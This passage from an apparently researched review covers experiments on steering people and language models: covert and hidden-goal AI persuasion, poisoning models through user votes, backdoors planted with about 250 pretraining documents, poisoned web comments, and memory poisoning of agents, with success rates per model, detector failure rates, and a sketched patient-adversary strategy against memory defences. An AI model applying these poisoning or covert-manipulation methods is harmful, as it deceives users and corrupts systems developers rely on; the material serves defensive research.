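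These opponents were poor learners by the standard of regret. Always defecting earns at least 1 per round in the prisoner's dilemma, whatever the other player does, and the better of the two fixed choices in matching pennies at least breaks even. A no-regret learner could not have settled at 0.10 or −0.99 in a long game, so the theoretical limits on steering no-regret learners don't apply to these opponents.

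### When shaping helps both sides

The same training helped both players when their interests were closer. In the stag hunt, nine out of ten pairs of ordinary learners settled on hunting hares, because hunting a stag is a bad choice unless the other player does it too. With a shaper, every pair learned to hunt stags. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the shaper led its opponent to cooperate and then kept cooperating itself, which nearly tripled the opponent's reward.

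The second result depended on the shaper's bonus for mutual cooperation. Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, but then its best reply to a defector is to cooperate, so a selfish opponent can exploit it.

The experiments used only one small model, and the players could not talk to each other. Larger models might be better at shaping, harder to shape, or both. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) used versions of the bandit and trust tasks to test older language models, including GPT-4, and found that some were easier to manipulate than others. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trains models in games where they have to cooperate while resisting exploitation.

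### Eight weeks of covert argument

Political opinions have proved much harder to change by stealth. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

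The eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because they assign people to persuasive conversations that a chatbot can't force on its users.

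The bandit adversary had several advantages over this chatbot. It controlled everything people could learn about the two squares, and nobody had an opinion about them beforehand. People who already have a view on an economic policy also hear about it from the news, friends and colleagues. The adversary had also practised on a model of human behaviour, and it could see the effect of each reward in the person's next choice, whereas a chatbot gets few signs of whether an argument has changed someone's mind.

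The covert chatbot may also have had too few chances to present facts. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems beat champion debaters and professional canvassers largely because they supplied more information, faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that was limited to human speed and message length. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that in conversations about conspiracy theories, an AI that gave relevant facts without trying to persuade reduced belief by about 12 points, roughly as much as one that tried to persuade. An AI that had to persuade without evidence did much worse. A chatbot that waits for its user to mention a policy may have little opportunity to give facts about it.

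An AI adviser with a hidden motive can still be persuasive. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some advisers had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option. These advisers shifted preferences towards that option by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones, and at least three quarters of participants still called them helpful. The participants had asked for advice, and the adviser could shape much of what they knew about the options.

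Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong effects in studies have not carried over to the real world. The eight-week experiment supports this for covert political argument. But successful covert steering would be hard to notice from outside, so a lack of known cases is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

The experiment also didn't test the strategy that the adversary learned in the trust task. The chatbot argued against the user's view whenever it could, instead of first agreeing for a few weeks to gain the user's confidence on the subject. A patient version might do better, but to train it, its designers would need to measure people's opinions along the way.

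## Can feedback, planted text and stored memories steer a language model?

Feedback, planted text and stored memories can all steer a language model in experiments, but they differ in whom they affect and for how long. If a company trains its chatbot on users' ratings, one person's votes can change the answers everyone gets, and the change lasts until later training reverses it. Text planted on the public web has no effect until a developer trains a model on it. It can then influence that model for as long as the model is in use, unless later training weakens the effect. Many assistants also keep memories between conversations. A false memory can take effect the next day, but usually for only one user, and it lasts until someone deletes it or other memories displace it.

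### Votes for a false answer

People who rate a chatbot's answers can't write the training examples themselves and can only vote on what the model writes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that votes can be enough to steer the model. Its simulated attacker got the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvoted the false one when it appeared. The random choice matters because a vote can't reinforce an answer the model never gives and adds little to one it always gives.

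The main experiments trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers. The attacker supplied 200 of these, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary ratings. In one experiment, the attacker's votes supported the claim that a "wag" is an African animal, although no such animal exists. When the model had to choose between this claim and the truth, it chose the claim 65 per cent of the time after training, up from 5 per cent before. With false financial headlines, the rate rose from 34 to 81 per cent. The model's score on a general test of knowledge hardly changed in either case.

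These multiple-choice figures overstate what an ordinary user would notice. When asked an open question such as "What is a wag?", the model answered from its earlier training, even when the attacker supplied up to 40 per cent of the ratings. The false claim appeared in 16 per cent of answers only when 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were poisoned. But after 200 votes for computer programs that skip a security check, the model skipped it in 60 per cent of the programs it wrote. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact.

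The number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73 per cent of the time. This is probably because the attacker's votes all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary votes concern other things and don't counteract them. Someone who cast four votes a day would reach 100 in 25 days.

The effect was much weaker with a second training method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and the false claim appeared in about 11 per cent of multiple-choice tests and 5 per cent of open answers. GPT-5, a far stronger model, gave the false statement in 43 per cent of trials when asked to choose at random. The first step of the attack therefore works on GPT-5 too, but the experiment did not include training it on the votes.

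The practical danger depends on how providers filter votes. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI as a company that periodically updates its models with user feedback, and note that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate. Providers could cap how far any account's votes can move an update, as the influence limiter does for raters, though fake accounts would weaken this cap too.

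### How few documents are enough?

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that at least one kind of attack takes about the same number of planted documents whatever the model's size. The documents taught a model to write gibberish whenever it saw a certain trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise, which security researchers call a backdoor. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training text, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

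Researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 planted documents created the backdoor but 100 did not, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text.

A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger is easy to measure but does limited harm, and planting more complex behaviour may take more documents. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor survives the safety training that models get before release. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

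The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to a backdoor that led a model to comply with harmful requests. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found a more complicated relationship in models trained to answer someone called Michael in German. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked at every amount of clean data tested, up to 400,000 examples, but with 500, adding enough clean data weakened it. Qwen3-8B barely learned the behaviour from 100,000 poisoned examples with no clean data, so in some cases clean data helps the attacker.

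Planted text also has to reach the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for comments on public web pages. They simulated each step instead of posting on real sites:

| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
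| The page passes the filters for language and quality | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

At that rate, getting 250 comments into a training set would take attempts on about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. But 250 comments may be far too few. The comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the documents in the backdoor study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would contain only about 3 per cent as much poisoned text as 250 of those documents.

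Graf and colleagues then tested whether such comments could make a model prefer one brand to another. They used models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and made poisoned text 0.1 per cent of the training data. After pretraining, the largest model favoured the promoted brand in 71.5 per cent of tests, compared with 52.5 per cent for a clean model. Most of this difference disappeared after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests, when the figures were 54.0 and 51.3 per cent. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect. Graf and colleagues also propose filtering comments separately from the rest of a page, or comparing copies of the page from different dates to see what someone has added, but they tested neither method.

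### False facts and later decisions

A developer might check for planted falsehoods by asking the model about them directly. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found that this check can mislead in both directions. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each fact. When asked directly, the models favoured the false capital between 95.8 and 100 per cent of the time.

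In a game, each model then answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether France's capital was among four named cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight cities. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models that had learned the true capitals. Overall accuracy fell by as much as 26 points, partly because answers that mixed the true and false capitals could point to a third city. Some facts that passed the direct check still led to wrong picks. Retraining on the truth restored the direct answers but not the decisions that depended on them.

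Tian and Rizoiu also used real Facebook posts about Australia's bushfires of 2019–20. The posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. But according to the police, 183 people faced legal action over fires of all kinds, and only 24 of them were charged with lighting fires deliberately. A model trained on the posts claimed in 15 of 36 answers that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. It often made this claim without giving the inflated number, so a check for the number alone would have missed most of what the model had picked up.

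### From document to memory to action

An assistant with memory saves facts about its user, such as a preferred airline, and looks them up when they seem relevant. It may also save a false "preference" that someone has hidden in a document the user asked it to read. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) followed such false memories through three stages in six models that were current in spring 2026. They measured each stage separately, so they could see how a model would use a false memory even if it rarely stored one. The table gives the results for memories meant to change an agent's actions, such as where it sends a file, when the user's later request was on a related subject.

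| Model | Stored | Retrieved later | Acted on once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 89% | 95% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much better than the other models at refusing to store these memories, but it acted on most of those already stored. It was less resistant to memories meant to change its conversations, such as a false belief or taste, and stored 64 per cent of them.

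When the later request was on another subject, the system retrieved the memory less than a fifth of the time. Across all three stages, Pulipaka and colleagues estimate that the attack succeeded in 3 to 66 per cent of related agent tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5 per cent of unrelated ones. They also tried some of their successful attacks on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, where each assistant stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases.

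How easily an agent can be manipulated through false memories depends on how it uses its memory as well as on the model behind it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a benchmark of 3,240 attacks on two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the same language model. Hermes saves more freely and loads its saved memories at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memories only when it chooses to. Hermes stored 67 per cent of the false memories and OpenClaw stored 34 per cent. Once stored, they affected a later session 65 per cent of the time in Hermes and 17 per cent in OpenClaw. Saving freely and loading memories automatically help an agent on long tasks, but they also make it easier to poison.

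### Many sessions later

A planted memory can also produce copies of itself. If an agent follows a false preference, the record of it doing so may become a new memory. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) traced this process in five memory systems. They planted one item in the first session and then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks. In a second version of the test, another language model first used trial runs to tune the item's wording to each memory system. The table shows how often the agent did what the attacker wanted in later tasks of the same kind.

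| Memory system | Untuned wording | Tuned wording |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | 20% | 30% |

With the tuned wording, copies appeared in 37 to 63 per cent of sessions in which the agent retrieved any planted content. Yang and colleagues suggest that several memories with the same message may make an instruction look like an established rule.

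In longer runs that mixed several kinds of task, the effect faded over about 30 sessions in four of the systems but stayed at around 15 per cent in Letta. It was weaker still when the agent's memory already held about 48 harmless conversations. The agent then followed the planted item in at most 5.3 per cent of later tasks, and never in Letta. But in 45 per cent of the runs with Memora, the item still affected at least one task.

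*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a hospital records assistant that uses one memory for all staff. The attacker, posing as an ordinary user, tried to make the assistant return another patient's data. With GPT-4o-mini and an empty memory, this worked 62 per cent of the time. With six genuine memories in place, it worked 7 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 38 per cent when the assistant looked up ten memories for each request instead of three, because it then retrieved more of the planted ones. Genuine memories therefore give some protection, but new users get the least because their assistants have few memories stored.

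### Blocking too much or too little

Some planted text contains an obvious command to remember something. Other text simply states a false fact, such as the wrong web address for logging in to the office network, and an assistant may save it because it looks useful. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors designed to find hidden commands in text:

| Detector | Obvious attacks caught | Subtle attacks caught | Harmless text flagged |
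|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 84% | 43% | 1% |
| CommandSans | 68% | 28% | 45% |
| PIGuard | 52% | 18% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 29% | 11% | 53% |

Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks raised the share of subtle attacks it caught to 47 per cent, but it then caught slightly fewer obvious ones and flagged 5 per cent of harmless text. An assistant can't tell from the wording that an address is false if the true one would look the same.

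Another approach is to tell the assistant not to save memories from outside documents. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automatic method to refine such instructions. With the refined version, Kimi K2.6 stored 6 per cent of the false memories about conversation, down from 95 per cent, and the assistants still saved what users directly asked them to. But when the researchers let the attack adapt to the new instructions, the figure rose to 65 per cent for Kimi, while it stayed at zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

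One defence is to give each memory its own trust score. Sunil and colleagues had a language model and a set of fixed checks rate every candidate from 0 to 1. The system stored only entries with high scores, and it lowered the scores as entries aged so that old memories would gradually lose influence. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, so the memory was safe but empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stored 82 of 151 candidates, each with a perfect score, and 54 of those were malicious. The model had accepted the attacker's explanations, so the score measured the model's confidence more than the safety of the memory. Filtering again at retrieval would have kept all 82.

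If the agent acts on a planted memory and saves a record of doing so, the record starts with a new date. Lowering the original's score as it ages then does little, unless the system also tracks which memories came from which. Ageing also lowers the scores of genuine facts that seldom change, such as an allergy.

The most promising results come from rules based on a memory's source as well as its content. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested such rules on office assistants that read email and calendar invitations. Without a defence, the assistants stored 98 per cent of the false items and acted on about 60 per cent. The strictest version scores each candidate memory on seven questions, including who sent it, whether it could change the assistant's behaviour and whether anyone can verify it. A second check screens memories when the assistant retrieves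 them.

Together, these checks cut the share of attacks that succeeded to below 12 per cent on average for three of the four language models, and to about 20 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest. The assistants did nearly as well as before on questions and tasks about a simulated working week. The defence handled polite false statements much better than PromptArmor, which caught 85 per cent of messages that gave open commands but only 6 per cent of polite ones. However, Torres and colleagues chose the scoring weights by intuition and did not test the defence against attackers who knew about it.

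### One planted item or a long campaign

In nearly all these memory experiments, the attacker plants something once and takes no further action. The hospital study allowed up to four messages, but the attacker planned them in advance, and sending four instead of two made little difference. Some attackers adapted their attacks, but only before reaching the victim, by practicing on other models or in a test environment. The evidence therefore covers planted items with delayed effects, but not an adversary that watches how an agent behaves over many sessions and adjusts its next message in response.

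Such an adversary could exploit rules based on a message's source. The rules that Torres and colleagues tested give a colleague's message 0.8 out of 1 for its source and an untrusted outsider's message zero. A supplier who sends accurate delivery dates for six months might move up that scale, or might simply leave the assistant with many true memories that make the next one look normal. One false change of bank details could then gain the supplier far more than they gave up by being honest. The adviser who told the truth while little was at stake used the same strategy. None of these studies measured how well it works on an assistant's memory.

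None of the memory defences described here comes with a proven guarantee. The certificates for poisoned data streams rely on a known formula for how each example changes the learner, whereas with stored memories a language model selects what to save and later interprets it. The guarantees for recommender systems rely on the user's own later ratings, but an assistant's user may never find out that the assistant has been copying a stranger on confidential emails.

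A simpler guarantee is possible if the program around the model, rather than the model itself, records where each piece of text came from and refuses to save anything the user didn't type. Attackers could then no longer plant memories through outside documents, however persuasive or patient they were. But the assistant also couldn't remember a meeting change it read about in the user's email, and the rule wouldn't protect the hospital, where the attacker was one of the users.
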